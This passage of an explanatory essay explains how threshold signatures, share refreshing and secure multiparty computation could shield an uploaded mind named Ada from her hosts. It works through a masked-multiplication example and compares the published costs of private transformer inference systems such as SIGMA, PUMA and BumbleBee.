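The signers can also replace their shares while keeping the same public key. Anna adds 2 to her share and Carl subtracts 2 from his, so they hold 5 and 2, which still add up to 7. A thief who copied Anna's old 3 and later steals Carl's new 2 adds them to get 5, which is useless. This works only if Anna and Carl delete the old shares.

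These measures do less to protect Ada's letters. An outside machine can hold her decryption key and send her each decrypted letter, but the host can read the letter as soon as it reaches her memory. The host can also request old letters in her name. A limit of ten letters a day would slow the host down, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a letter.

### Splitting the mind

The host can impersonate Ada because it has all of her. Secure multiparty computation would change this by splitting every number in her brain among several hosts. Together they would run her, but no single host could read her. A threshold signature is a very small computation of this kind.

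To add split numbers, each host just adds its own pieces, but to multiply them, the hosts need random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose a signal of 6 reaches a connection of strength 5. The hosts already have pieces of two random masks, 2 and 4, and of their product, 8.

1. The hosts subtract the masks and reveal the differences, 5 − 2 = 3 and 6 − 4 = 2. The masks are secret, so these numbers reveal nothing about the 5 or the 6.
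2. The answer is 8 + 3·4 + 2·2 + 3·2 = 30. The 8, the 4 and the first 2 in 2·2's mask are still in pieces, so each host multiplies its own pieces by the public numbers and adds them up. One host also adds the public 3·2.
3. The hosts now hold pieces of 30, which is 5 × 6, and none of them has seen the 5, the 6 or the 30.

Each multiplication needs new masks, because reusing them would reveal how the hidden numbers had changed.

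If Ada's hosts didn't collude, this would settle the question of who is asking for a signature. Her password, her decision and her key would exist only in pieces, and the hosts would assemble only the finished signature. A single host couldn't start a copy of her or rewind her, because the others would have to supply their pieces from the same moment. Ben could send her a private letter by splitting it among the hosts himself.

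### What splitting a mind would cost

The closest measurements again come from language models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption or both. The table gives its figures for three of these, SIGMA, PUMA and BumbleBee, with projections for a larger model.

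| System | Hosts | Measured, 7 to 13 billion connection strengths | Projected, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two, plus a dealer who prepares one-use keys | 23–38 seconds per pass, using 255–419 GB of keys | About 2 minutes, using 1.4 TB of keys |
| PUMA | Three | 164 seconds per token | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two | 832 seconds per token | About 2.3 hours |

The rows don't show which system is best, because the tests used different hardware and assumptions. SIGMA's times also leave out preparing and delivering the one-use keys, which do a similar job to the masks. Das and colleagues estimate that sending the 1.4 terabytes over a fast local network would take about 20 minutes, far longer than the computation.

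An unprotected model with 70 billion connection strengths takes tens of milliseconds per token, so splitting it makes it roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. At that rate, one second of Ada's life would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours on hardware that could otherwise run her in real time. The estimate for FHE on current GPUs, five and a half hours, falls within this range. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts the overhead of trusted hardware at less than 7%.

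According to Das and colleagues, the largest model run with full protection has stayed at 13 billion connection strengths since 2024. A human brain has over 7,000 times as many connections. *FuseFSS* (2026) did cut the time to run a much smaller model, BERT-large, from 4.0 seconds with SIGMA to 3.0 seconds, but each run still used up 37 gigabytes of keys.

The distance between hosts also limits how fast Ada can run. A signal takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre. If each one-millisecond step of her brain needed ten exchanges between hosts that far apart, the step would take at least five milliseconds, and she would run at least five times slower than real time on any hardware. Putting the hosts in one building would remove most of the delay, but a single burglar or court order could then reach all of them. Adding hosts makes collusion harder but slows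 the calculation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time for a calculation from under a second to several seconds, even without network delays.

Most of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed also assume that every host follows the protocol. A dishonest host could add 1 to its piece of a number and change Ada's refusal into consent, much as a host can alter encrypted data under FHE. Protocols that catch such cheating exist, but they require considerably more computing resources.

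Even honest hosts might not stay separate. Each could keep snapshots of its pieces of Ada for decades. If one company bought the others, it could combine snapshots from the same moment and recover all of her, including every key she had at the time.
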